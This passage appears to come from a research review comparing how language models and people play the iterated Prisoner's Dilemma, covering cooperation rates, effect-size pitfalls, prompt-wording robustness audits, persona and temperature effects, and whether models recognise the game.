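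The equilibrium condition is lenient because it assumes that the other player will cooperate until provoked. A stricter condition allows for doubt. Suppose a player thinks the other is equally likely to use Grim Trigger or Always Defect. Grim Trigger then earns at least as much as Always Defect if

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P) / (T − S).

With the usual payoffs, this threshold is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the equilibrium condition. If R rises from 3 to 4, the two thresholds fall to 0.4 and 0.25. Cooperation is therefore safer when R or the continuation probability is higher. Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 results suggest that cooperation prevails among people only when conditions are more favourable than even the stricter threshold requires.

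A few simple strategies account for most human play. Fontana and colleagues cite experiments by Romero and Rosokha (2018) in which people favoured Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger. They also summarise Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates, in which 70% to 90% of the strategies most resembled Always Defect when R was far below T and the game was likely to be short. When R was closer to T and the game was likely to last, people were more forgiving and Tit for Tat accounted for a larger share.

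### Are models "nicer than humans"?

Fontana and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are more cooperative than people, and that Llama 3 is closer to people. They compared the strategies that best fitted the models with those that economists had found in people, and did not test any people themselves.

"Unfavourable conditions" means different things in the two sets of experiments. The people had a low reward for cooperating and a game that would probably end soon, whereas the models faced an opponent that defected more often than it cooperated. A person who always defects in a short game with a low R may be playing the only equilibrium, so we can infer little about how the same person would play 100 rounds with the usual payoffs against a random program.

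A fair comparison has to match at least six features.

| Feature | Human experiments | Fontana and colleagues' models |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Several values of R | 5, 3, 1 and 0 |
| Horizon | Random ending | 100 rounds, announced |
| Opponent | Another person | A program that ignored the model's moves |
| Instructions | Written for participants | A prompt tuned on Llama 2 |
| Experience | Many games in succession | Each game a fresh start |
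| Incentives | Money | Points with no value outside the game |

These differences affect cooperation in opposite ways. Cooperation never raises a player's score against a random program, and an announced ending further reduces the reason to cooperate, so the models had less strategic reason to cooperate than the people did. But people in unfavourable games had learned over many games to stop cooperating, and defection earned them real money. A model that starts afresh is more like a person in their first game. The data do not show which influences are stronger, so they do not establish whether the models are more or less nice than people.

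Researchers could close most of the gaps between human and model experiments by reusing a human experiment. Some suitable ones already use scripted opponents. Hilbe and colleagues had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer strategies, without telling them the exact length or that their opponent was a computer. A model could play against the same strategies under the same instructions.

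### One experiment for people and models

De Melo and colleagues compared models with people in the investment game, using the instructions, reputations, scripts and faces from their earlier human study. They ran the older models about as many times as there had been human participants. The main feature they could not match was the incentive, since only the people were paid and could win the lottery.

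On average, people cooperated less than Claude 3.5 and more than GPT-4o. In an analysis of people and the three older models together, Claude 3.5 cooperated most, at 56.8%, and GPT-4o least, at 42.9%. Even with the same game and the same opponents, whether a model cooperates more than people depends on the model.

The last round separates people from models more clearly. The table shows how often each cooperated with generous scripts in round 20.

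| Opponent's reputation | People | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 57% | 100% | 84% | 98% |
| Unknown | 53% | 100% | 71% | 98% |
| Bad | 47% | 100% | 65% | 19% |

People split almost evenly between cooperating and defecting regardless of reputation, and 171 of 329 cooperated overall. Claude 3.5 and, later, Claude 4.6 always cooperated, while GPT-5.2 never did. Each of these models behaved like many copies of one kind of person, while a sample of people includes both those who cooperate and those who defect.

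#### Why the effect sizes are hard to compare

De Melo and colleagues also compared how strongly people and models responded to the opponent's strategy. Partial eta squared was 0.957 for Claude 3.5 and 0.183 for people. These values do not show that strategy mattered five times as much to Claude.

The measure also depends on how much play varies within each condition, and a simple case shows how much this can matter. Take two groups of equal size, one facing each script. Let D be the difference between the groups' average cooperation rates, and σ the standard deviation of the rates within each group. Then

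partial eta squared = D² / (D² + 4σ²).

Suppose people and Claude both cooperate 30 percentage points more with generous scripts than with extorters. If the standard deviation within each group is 3.18 points for Claude and 31.7 points for people, the formula gives 0.957 for Claude and 0.183 for people. Since both respond to strategy by the same amount, the gap between these values comes entirely from the difference in spread.

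Such a difference in spread is plausible. De Melo and colleagues say that the older models' play varied much less than people's, and gave this as one reason for running the newer models only ten times per condition. People facing the same script also differ in character, experience and attention, whereas repeated runs of a model differ only through the randomness in its output and the effects of that randomness on the rest of the game. Lowering the model's temperature would usually reduce this randomness, moving partial eta squared towards 1 for any factor that changed play even slightly.

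The difference between people and models is not purely an artefact, though. A cooperation rate must lie between 0 and 100%, which limits its variance, so the difference between generous and extorting scripts can be no larger than the square root of partial eta squared. For people, that limit is √0.183 = 0.43, or about 43 percentage points. The average difference for the three newer models was 73.5 points, so they responded to strategy more strongly than people did, but this is visible only in the cooperation rates and not in the effect sizes. Researchers who compare people with models should report the difference in rates and the spread separately.

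### Five small models and a human baseline

Some researchers want models to stand in for human participants, which is more demanding than comparing the two. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, October 2026) tested five small open models for this purpose. Its human data come from two long experiments described in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022). People kept the same partner throughout one experiment and changed partners every round in the other.

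Gao and Raffo used the same payoffs (4, 3, 1 and 0) for 100 rounds and called the moves blue and yellow. In the fixed-partner condition, both players saw the history of the game. In the shuffled condition, they told one player in the prompt that its opponent would keep changing, and gave the other player no memory. The table gives the rates that they report as exact figures.

| Player | Fixed partner | Shuffled partners |
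|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28.0% | 50.0% |

Falcon 7B cooperated more than 87% of the time with both fixed and shuffled partners. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more than people did in both conditions, and more with shuffled partners than with a fixed one. None of the five models matched people's overall cooperation rates, and none reproduced the large drop in cooperation that people showed when their partners kept changing.

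Phi's cooperation rate with a fixed partner was about half the human rate, although Gao and Raffo describe the two as relatively close. Phi is the exception to their general finding that models cooperate too much.

The evidence that these five models differ from people is weaker than the size of the gaps suggests. Each model seems to have played one 100-round game per condition, so each percentage describes a single game. Blue was always the cooperative move and the first option in the prompt, so Qwen may have chosen it in every round to cooperate or just because it came first. The prompt also gave the model a persona, telling it that it was "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies".

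The shuffled condition also differs from the human one in what players could learn from past moves, and this difference could matter more. People with changing partners still experienced each defection and could become more wary. The model's prompt contained no history of its opponents' moves, so the model had no defections to react to. Its high cooperation may reflect that missing information rather than a general trust in strangers.

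The average scores add no evidence beyond the cooperation rates, because with these payoff values a population that cooperates at rate c averages 1 + 2c points a round. Over 100 rounds, this formula gives 212.2 points for people with fixed partners and 157 for people with shuffled partners, exactly the averages that Gao and Raffo report. The models' high scores mainly show that cooperative models were playing copies of themselves.

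### A network of people and a network of models

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, June 2026) is a larger study with a better human benchmark. It recreated an experiment in which hundreds of people each occupied a position in a network. In every round, each player chose one move and played it against all their neighbours. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between two and 16 neighbours. In control conditions, the connections changed every round.

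For each neighbour, a player earned 7 points if both cooperated, 10 if the player defected and the neighbour cooperated, and nothing otherwise. This is a borderline Prisoner's Dilemma because a player facing a defector earns the same by cooperating (S) as by defecting (P).

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues reused the instructions given to human players and told the models that their neighbours were human, which substantially affected how they played. The researchers first ran nine open models on the lattice, and cooperation differed markedly between models. They used Llama 4 for the rest of the study because it came closest to the human data. The next table gives the average cooperation rate, with the standard deviation across individual players in brackets.

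| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Varied, fixed | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Lattice, changing | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Varied, changing | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

At the group level, cooperation among Llama 4 agents followed the same general course as among people. It fell early, then levelled off, and ended at a similar level on both fixed networks. Llama 4's average cooperation rates differed from the human ones by 4 to 9 points. It cooperated less than people in three of the four conditions, which is further evidence against a general rule that models cooperate more.

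Llama 4 matched people less closely in how it responded to changing connections. When connections kept changing, people cooperated about 8 points less on both networks, while Llama 4 cooperated 5 points less on the lattice but 5 points more on the varied network.

The match was even worse for individual players. On the lattice, some people cooperated far more than others, while nearly all the Llama 4 players cooperated at similar rates. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured the mismatch as the average shift in individual cooperation rates needed to turn one population into the other. They repeated the calculation for identical random players that cooperated at the average human rate. On the varied fixed network, the distance from the human data was 9.1 points for Llama 4 and 7.4 for the random players. On the changing lattice, it was 13.6 for Llama 4 and 12.5 for the random players. The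 random players had the advantage of being given the human average, but they had no strategy. Llama 4 was closer to the human data than the random players on the varied network with changing connections, at 10.9 points to 12.6.

The researchers also calculated how likely players were to cooperate given the share of their neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round. They did this separately for players who had themselves cooperated or defected in that round. On the fixed lattice, when Llama 4 had cooperated, its chance of cooperating again typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. When it had defected, having more cooperative neighbours changed its chance of cooperating in the opposite direction to people's.

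Replacing a fifth of the models with random players reduced the first of these errors to about 26 points and often brought the spread closer to the human one, but it did not correct the models' responses. Adding noise to make simulated people more realistic can therefore make their behaviour more varied without reproducing the reasons that human behaviour varies.

### What a match of averages shows

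A model whose average cooperation rate matches people's may be good enough to predict how much a group will cooperate in total under nearly the same conditions. The match does not show that the model would respond as people do if the conditions changed.

Changing partners halved people's cooperation but nearly doubled Phi's. Averaged over the two conditions, however, people cooperated 42.3% of the time and Phi 39.0%, so a study that reported only these averages would make Phi look like a reasonable substitute for people.

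Different rules can also produce exactly the same average within one condition. If a player cooperates with probability b after its own cooperation and a after its own defection, its long-run cooperation rate c satisfies

c = bc + a(1 − c), so c = a / (1 − b + a).

A player with b = 0.8 and a = 0.1 cooperates a third of the time, and so does one with b = 0.2 and a = 0.4. If something persuades everyone to cooperate for one round, 80% of the first kind of player will cooperate in the next round, but only 20% of the second. Someone testing a policy on the wrong kind of simulated player would badly misjudge its effect, even though the average cooperation rates matched beforehand.

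A useful test therefore includes a change whose effect on people's play is already known, such as a switch from fixed to changing partners. The researcher should choose the model and prompt using data from one condition, then check whether the same model and prompt reproduce people's play in the other. Llama 4's fit on the lattice could not serve as such a test, because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues had picked Llama 4 from nine models for that fit.

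## Testing whether a result survives a change of wording or model

A cooperation rate measured with one model and one prompt may depend on the prompt's wording. Before experimenters can attribute the rate to the model, they need to check whether it stays much the same when they reword the prompt. They also need to test a second model before they can say anything about language models in general.

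A fair test of whether a result survives rewording changes only how the prompt's text looks. Some prompt changes also alter the game, and a good player should respond to those.

| Change | What it alters | Expected effect if the result is about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, continuation probability, opponent's strategy | The game | Play changes where the best reply changes |
| Layout, neutral labels, order of the options, format of the history | The presentation | Play stays about the same |
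| Moral wording, cover story, relationship between the players | The presentation, and perhaps how a player values the outcomes | Play may change, so the claim has to name the framing |

### One persona in three layouts

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argue that a claim should be no stronger than the checks behind it. Their main evidence comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they analyse it more fully in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*.

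GPT-5.2 and the three other models played against copies of themselves, in addition to the ten-round games against four fixed opponents described earlier. Each condition had 30 games. Every prompt contained a persona that told the model to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's play, adjust its strategy to gain an advantage, and stay competitive. The researchers wrote this persona in three formats: a short paragraph, a bulleted list and a four-row table.

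The table below gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when each model played a copy of itself.

| Model | List instead of prose | Table instead of prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when its persona was written in prose and 23.0% when it was written as a bulleted list. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 62 to 88 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. A researcher who tested only one format would have called GPT-5.2 either highly cooperative or hostile, depending on the format.

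GPT-5.2's average score also fell, by 1.48 points a round. The fall would have been 2 × 0.752 = 1.50 points if every lost cooperative move had come from rounds that changed from mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The list therefore led mostly to mutual defection, with few extra rounds in which one copy exploited the other.

The prose version includes "while staying competitive" as part of the instruction to seek an advantage, whereas the list has "Stay strategic and competitive" as a separate instruction. This difference could explain some of the drop, but it can't easily explain all of it in GPT-5.2, which cooperated in 97% of rounds with the table even though the table uses the same four phrases as the list. However, the table labels the competitive phrase "Style", which may make it seem less important.

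The persona's goals also conflict, since seeking long-term payoff favours cooperating with a copy, while seeking an advantage suggests defecting. A prompt with less conflicting goals or no persona might be less sensitive to layout, but Ye and colleagues used this persona in every condition.

The handling of invalid answers could also cause errors. If a model twice failed to give a readable move, the program recorded a defection, so a layout that produced more unreadable answers would make the model seem more hostile. Anyone who uses this rule should report the share of invalid answers for each version of the prompt.

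### The effect of the opponent

Against the four fixed opponents, replacing prose with the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points, much less than in self-play. Replacing prose with the table changed it by 59 points, although the same replacement had almost no effect in self-play.

Against Always Cooperate, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with prose, according to the position paper. Defecting against this opponent earns 5 points instead of 3, so GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in practically every round with the prose persona and in practically none with the table. With the list, it earned 1.46 points less than with the table, which implies that it cooperated about 73% of the time. An experimenter who tested only self-play would conclude that the table was harmless, even though it had the largest effect against Always Cooperate.

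Ye and colleagues subtract the average effect against fixed opponents from the effect in self-play, and call a positive difference amplification. For the change from prose to a list, the difference was 48 points for GPT-5.2, 46 for Claude, 29 for Gemini and −9 for DeepSeek.

Self-play can amplify a small change. Suppose a player uses Grim Trigger but has a 10% chance in each round of defecting without provocation. Against Always Cooperate, it cooperates in 90% of rounds. When two such players meet, one stray defection ends cooperation for both, and over ten rounds each cooperates only about 45% of the time. A change of wording that raised the chance of a stray defection from zero to 10% would therefore lower cooperation by 10 percentage points against Always Cooperate and by about 55 in self-play.

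However, whether self-play amplifies sensitivity in these two models depends on which layouts the researcher compares. When the table replaces the prose, the difference becomes −58 points for GPT-5.2 and −29 for Claude, so self-play hid the effect of the layout.

The comparison also changes how the prompt describes the opponent. It described the opponent as following a fixed policy unknown to the model in the games against fixed strategies, and as a model with the same prompt framing in self-play. A model might exploit a fixed program but cooperate with a player it expects to think as it does. An experimenter could separate the effect of the description from the effect of two models reacting to each other by running self-play under each description.

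### Moral wording, risk and the format of the history

Ye and colleagues also kept the prose persona and changed how the prompt described the game. In the moral version, the options were to cooperate fairly with the other person or to exploit them for personal gain. In self-play, this wording clearly increased cooperation by a large amount only in GPT-5.2, where it rose 19.3 points compared with the standard wording. DeepSeek's cooperation rose 2.2 points, and the estimated changes for Claude (+0.8) and Gemini (−9.0) were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

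GPT-5.2's increase also suggests a wording effect that the researchers did not set out to measure. Cooperation can't exceed 100%, so an increase of 19.3 points means that GPT-5.2 cooperated at most 80.7% of the time with the standard wording. In the layout experiment, with the same prose persona and payoffs, its rate was 98.2%, at least 17 points higher. One likely reason is that the standard wording in the framing experiment told the model to maximise its total points, while the basic prompt asked for "a reasonable action".

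A third version of the game, framed around risk, described cooperation as "safer but vulnerable" and defection as "riskier but potentially higher reward". This is misleading, because defection always earns at least 1 point and cooperation can earn nothing. A model that played differently after reading it might have been responding to a false description of the payoffs. The moral and risk versions also left out the name "Prisoner's Dilemma", which the standard version included. A version meant to be equivalent should change one thing at a time and contain no false statements.

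The format of the history had smaller effects. The researchers showed past rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference in self-play was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude and 1.0 for DeepSeek. For Gemini it was 13.8 points but not statistically significant, so it remains unclear whether format affects that model. The number of past rounds shown can matter much more than their format, as in the memory-window tests.

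#### How much weight the small effects can bear

The p-values in the position paper are not adjusted for the number of comparisons. With three layouts, three framings and four history formats, there are 12 pairwise comparisons of self-play cooperation for each model, or 48 in all. If none of these changes had an effect, we would still expect two or three of the p-values to fall below 0.05 by chance.

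The fuller study uses Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of m p-values to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. Ye and colleagues apply it separately to each model and each type of change, rather than to all 48 comparisons together, so among three layout comparisons the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.017. The drops of more than 70 points remain significant under any correction, but an effect of two or three points needs to be replicated.

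The social-media simulation in the same two papers shows why, because a different factor was significant in each. In the position paper, GPT-5.2 agents given a longer feed interacted more with others who shared their views (p = 0.014), while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the fuller study, more frequent activity had a significant effect and the longer feed did not.

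### Framing and payoffs in earlier models

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model responds more to the payoffs or to the story used to present them. They combined four games with five settings: a summit between heads of state, a meeting between chief executives, a conference on joint environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues competing for promotion, and a chat between friends. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each made 300 single decisions for each of the 20 combinations.

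The games used the same four payoffs in different orders.

| Game | Order of the payoffs |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S |
| Harmony game | R > T > S > P |

GPT-4 responded mainly to the payoffs. Outside the setting with friends, it mostly cooperated in the Stag Hunt and the harmony game, where R is higher than T, and mostly defected in the other two games, where T is higher. This suggests that its choices depended on whether defecting against a cooperator earned more points than cooperating, and depended little on whether P or S was higher.

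GPT-4 cooperated in every game when the players were presented as friends. Its explanations cited the value of a lasting relationship, even though the prompt described the game differently. Framing is a special case because telling a model that the other player is a friend leaves the stated payoffs unchanged, but a sensible reader may infer real consequences beyond them.

Lorè and Heydari estimated how much each game and each setting helped to predict a model's choices. On average, games mattered about three times as much as settings for GPT-4, the reverse was true for GPT-3.5, and Llama 2 fell in between. The ratio for GPT-3.5 is less meaningful because the model defected most of the time whatever the game or setting, so neither predicted its choices well.

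These models are long out of date, and they made only single decisions. The design is still worth copying because it tests both a change that should affect play and one that may not need to affect it.

### Personas and temperature

Other researchers change the persona's character and keep the layout constant. For *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 characters, including a trusting psychology student, a mechanic who had been cheated, and a student who likes to gamble. Four small open models played each character in a 15-round game with the usual payoffs, in which "split" meant cooperate and "steal" meant defect. The partner was GPT-4.1 mini, and the two players exchanged messages in Portuguese before each decision.

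Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds. Phi4 and Ministral 3B split in nearly every round whichever persona they played, while two Gemma models varied more. The effect of a persona therefore depended on the model, as the effect of its layout did in the experiments by Ye and colleagues.

The finer results are much less certain. Leon and colleagues played 160 games, one for each combination of character, model and temperature. They found that "analytical" characters exploited the partner most, but only two of the 20 characters were in that group, one of them the gambler. The partner had no fixed strategy, so it may have treated the characters differently. Ministral also often revealed its next move in its message to the partner.

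Temperature had little effect on phi4 and Ministral. Gemma 3 12B most often resembled Win-Stay Lose-Shift, Grim Trigger or Always Cooperate at a temperature of 0.3, and Tit for Tat or Always Cooperate at 0.7. The paper describes the decisions as deterministic, made at a temperature of zero, so the two settings seem to have changed only the conversation. Gemma's apparent change of strategy could easily be noise, because each combination was played only once. The published rule for recognising Grim Trigger is also too loose, since it includes any game in which the model split in round 1 and stole at least once, provided the partner stole in the last round.

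Temperature can strongly affect the cooperation rate when a model has no firm preference. A model that would choose "Cooperate" 20% of the time at a temperature of 1 would do so about 12% of the time at 0.7, the main setting of Fontana and colleagues. The rate would be about 15% at 0.8, which Lorè and Heydari used, and only 1% at 0.3. Ye and colleagues used 0.3 and also restricted the model to the most likely words that together make up 95% of the probability, which would remove even that 1%. The three studies could therefore report different cooperation rates for a model with the same underlying preference.

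Fontana and colleagues tested different temperatures and found high correlations between the resulting curves. This supports the claim that their models cooperate more with friendlier opponents, but not a claim about how much they cooperate.

### A procedure for checking a result

Ye and colleagues propose an "audit card" that links a claim to the checks that support it. The following procedure adapts the card to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

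1. **State the claim.** Name the model, the opponent and the measure, as in "GPT-5.2 cooperates in at least 80% of rounds with a copy of itself". A vague claim such as "GPT-5.2 is cooperative" can survive almost any result.

2. **List equivalent versions of the prompt.** These might include two layouts, two orders of the options, two pairs of neutral labels and two formats for the history. Ask someone who doesn't know the results to check that the versions give the same instructions, and put the comprehension questions to the model with each one. Add at least one change to the game that ought to affect play, such as a much shorter horizon. A model that always gives the same answer would pass every test of wording, and only a change to the game would expose it.

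3. **Decide in advance what counts as survival.** The criterion could be that cooperation stays above 80% in every version, or that no two versions differ by more than 10 points. A difference that is not statistically significant isn't enough, because a small experiment can miss a large effect. If cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 25 points between games, comparing two versions with 30 games each gives a margin of error of about 13 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 190 games per version.

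4. **Run the same versions on several families of models.** Someone who tested the list and the prose only on DeepSeek V3.2 would have found a difference of about one point and concluded that layout hardly matters.

5. **Report the result for every version.** GPT-5.2's average over the three layouts was 73%, a rate that describes none of them. Playing more games with each layout would not make this average a better guide to a fourth layout.

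The audit card allows four verdicts. A claim is *robust* if it meets the criterion in every version and the test had enough versions and precision. It is *scope-limited* if it holds only under some meaningful conditions, such as a moral framing, and *implementation-sensitive* if a choice that should be irrelevant overturns it. It is *inconclusive* if the test had too few versions or too little precision. Ye and colleagues judge the claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably with itself to be implementation-sensitive.

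### A ranking that reverses

Suppose an experimenter wants to claim that model A is more cooperative than model B. They decide in advance that A must cooperate significantly more than B in each of three layouts. Each model plays 100 games per layout against the same opponent. The results that follow are invented.

| Layout | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 90% | 70% | +20 |
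| List | 40% | 65% | −25 |
| Table | 85% | 72% | +13 |
| Average | 72% | 69% | +3 |

With a standard deviation of 25 points between games, each of the three differences has a margin of error of about 7 points, so all three are clearly different from zero. If the experimenter had used only prose, they would have published a significant result in favour of A, while a colleague who used only the list would have published the opposite. Each could keep replicating their own result without discovering why they disagreed.

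The claim fails despite A's small lead in the average, because adding another list-like layout would put B ahead. The experimenter can still report that A cooperates more than B with the prose persona, which may be enough for someone who uses that exact prompt. They can also report that A's rate varied by 50 points across the layouts and B's by only 7. That difference may be more useful than the ranking for predicting how the models will behave under prompts that other people write.

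### How much checking a claim needs

Ye and colleagues ask for modest checks when a simulation only suggests a hypothesis, stronger ones when it is meant to explain why something happens, and the strongest when it informs a policy.

| Claim | Minimum check |
|---|---|
| This model cooperated in 98% of rounds with this prompt | Repeated games with the same prompt |
| This model tends to cooperate with a copy of itself | Several equivalent prompts and more than one temperature |
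| Moral wording makes models more cooperative | Several moral and neutral wordings, on several families of models |
| Developers should use this model to negotiate for people | All of these, and tests in realistic negotiations |

Cost is a reasonable objection, since five versions, four models and 190 games per combination make 3,800 games, even with a single opponent. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers can start with the choices most likely to affect the claim, and that reporting what they left untested helps others fill the gaps. A small laboratory can also make a narrower claim.

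A more basic objection is that the results of all experiments depend on their design. Survey results depend on the sample and the wording, and the results of conventional computer simulations depend on their starting conditions. Lorè and Heydari point out that people playing social dilemmas have also chosen differently depending on whether the experimenter presented the game as a Wall Street venture or a community effort. On this view, critics hold language models to a standard that no other subject could meet.

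Ye and colleagues accept the premise but draw the opposite conclusion, that experiments on language models need their own routine for dealing with prompt sensitivity, because a prompt can vary in countless ways and nobody can tell by reading it which variations will matter. Other fields already have routines for their own sensitivities. In a multiverse analysis, for example, social scientists repeat their analysis under every reasonable set of choices and report all the results.

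This is a good argument for testing several wordings, but it leaves open how much sensitivity is too much. Human players would be a useful benchmark. An experimenter could give people the same persona instructions as prose, a list and a table, and measure how much their cooperation changes. If it changed by only a few points, a 75-point change in a model would be a peculiarity of the model. If people also cooperated much less after reading the list, the layouts were not equivalent, and the model may have been responding to a real difference in what they convey.

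## What the moves can and cannot show about a model's dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to treat others in a certain way across situations, but a log of moves comes from a single situation. To infer a disposition from the log, a researcher has to rule out other reasons for the same moves and then show that the tendency also appears outside the game.

### Five explanations of a cooperative move

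A model may cooperate because it is following a norm of fairness, has calculated that cooperation will earn it more points, has misunderstood the game, is pursuing an objective set by the prompt, or is repeating what textbooks recommend. The table gives a control for each explanation.

| Explanation | Control | Result that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of fairness | Say that the other player chose all its moves before the game, and announce the last round | The model still cooperates with a cooperative partner, although this loses points |
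| Calculated self-interest | Use Tit for Tat as the opponent and vary the continuation probability from 0.25 to 0.9 | It cooperates only when the game is likely to last |
| Misunderstanding | Swap R and P, so that two defectors earn more than two cooperators | It goes on cooperating |
| Obedience to the stated objective | Compare no objective, the model's own points and both players' total | Its play follows the objective |
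| Imitation of a textbook answer | Change the labels, the story and the payoffs, but keep T > R > P > S | Its play changes |

The control for misunderstanding is new to this report. With R and P swapped, defecting earns 5 points instead of 1 if the other player cooperates, and 3 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two defectors get 3 points each, while two cooperators get 1 each, so a selfish player and a fair-minded one should both defect. A model that keeps cooperating has misread the payoffs or is responding to the word "cooperate". The harmony game can't reveal this, because a model that always cooperates gets a perfect score in it.

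The explanations overlap. Any norm of fairness in a language model presumably comes from text, like an imitated answer, but a model with the norm would also follow it in situations that don't look like the textbook game. Self-interest and obedience predict the same moves whenever the prompt tells the model to collect points, so only changing the objective can separate them.

### A model that cooperates in 90% of rounds with Tit for Tat

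Suppose a model plays 100 rounds against Tit for Tat and cooperates in 90 of them. Its ten defections are isolated, and none comes in the last round. Each defection earns it 5 points and then 0 in the next round, instead of the 3 and 3 it would have earned by cooperating, so it finishes with 290 points out of a possible 302. Any of the five explanations could account for this record.

Now the model plays an opponent that cooperates at random 90% of the time, and the prompt states that this opponent chose all its moves before the game. If the model again cooperates in 90 rounds, it can expect 289 points, almost the same as before, but this time it could have earned 460 by defecting throughout. Calculated self-interest is therefore no longer a good explanation, unless the model missed the statement or did not treat it as true. The timing of its defections now also helps explain its play. If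 they come right after the opponent's defections, the model is responding in kind, as a norm of reciprocity would require, whereas scattered defections look more like noise.

Cooperation in an announced last round would be further evidence against self-interest, but the model may have failed to consider that the game was ending. The experimenter can check for this by asking a fresh copy of the model what it would gain by defecting in that round. A wrong answer suggests an oversight, and a right answer makes one less likely, although models don't always use what they can work out. Each game has only one last round, so the experimenter needs about 100 games to measure a last-round cooperation rate of 90% to within 6 percentage points.

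Finally, the experimenter disguises the game by renaming the actions "Circle" and "Square". If cooperation falls from 90% to 50%, any claim that the model is cooperative has to specify the labels. If it stays at 90%, a general tendency to cooperate becomes more plausible, but the model may have recognised the game despite the new labels. A large fall is therefore stronger evidence against a general tendency than a steady rate is for one.

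### Does the model recognise the game?

Researchers disguise the game to stop models from reciting what their training data says about it. Gao and Raffo, for example, never named the Prisoner's Dilemma or mentioned a prison. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that such disguises work. They took a prompt from another group's study, in which two players gained points for choosing the same option and lost points for choosing different ones, and asked 14 models whether it reminded them of anything in social science. Most identified it as a coordination game. Most also gave the correct strategy after a match, which is to repeat the same choice. Barrie and Törnberg argue that replacing the options with unfamiliar symbols probably wouldn't stop models from recognizing the game.

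Their question invites an academic answer, so the responses show that models can recognise a game when asked, not that they do so while playing. Play in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself provides better evidence. The newer models that de Melo and colleagues tested mentioned tit-for-tat when explaining their moves in the disguised investment game. In one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Flash justified a cooperative opening by calling tit-for-tat "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving", which are Axelrod's terms. The match had a 75% chance of ending after one round, so Axelrod's advice didn't apply.

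Recognising the game matters only if it changes how a model plays. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) test this most directly in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They had four open models play copies of themselves for 50 rounds with the usual payoffs. The models answered each round with only the name of an action. The researchers then removed clues to the game's identity step by step. The table gives the cooperation rate of one of the two players.

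| Version of the prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game and gives mutual defection as its equilibrium | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Names the game only | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Doesn't name the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Doesn't name it, and doubles each payoff and adds 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Also calls the actions Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

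The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" affected how the three larger models played, but the name of the game and the size of the payoffs hardly mattered. The smallest model defected almost every time when the prompt named the game and cooperated far more when it did not, although the payoffs were the same. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that it was recognising a famous game rather than calculating from the payoffs. The sampled results for the altered prompts come from only three to five runs each, and some varied widely, so small differences in the table mean little.

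Replacing each payoff x with 2x + 1 preserves the ranking of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the differences between them. A player that responds to the structure of the game should ignore the change, and the larger models mostly did. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a broader version of this control, with payoffs scaled up and down for several models and languages.

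Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 random games, all with neutral labels. The three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time in the six that were social dilemmas, which suggests that their perfect cooperation in the named game did not reflect a general tendency to cooperate. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recognising the game, because random payoffs can also make defection more rewarding than in the standard game.

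Relabelling the actions removes both the clue to which game is being played and the pleasant word "Cooperate", so we can't tell from the cooperation rates which of them mattered. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos therefore estimated which action the smallest model favoured after each of its 32 layers. It favoured "Defect" for about the first three quarters of them. Its preference for "Cooperate" then rose sharply to 95%, before falling to 39% at the last layer. This surge appeared in every version that used those two words and in none that used Circle and Square. The researchers also found it in the model before its developer had trained it to follow instructions, so it probably comes from ordinary text.

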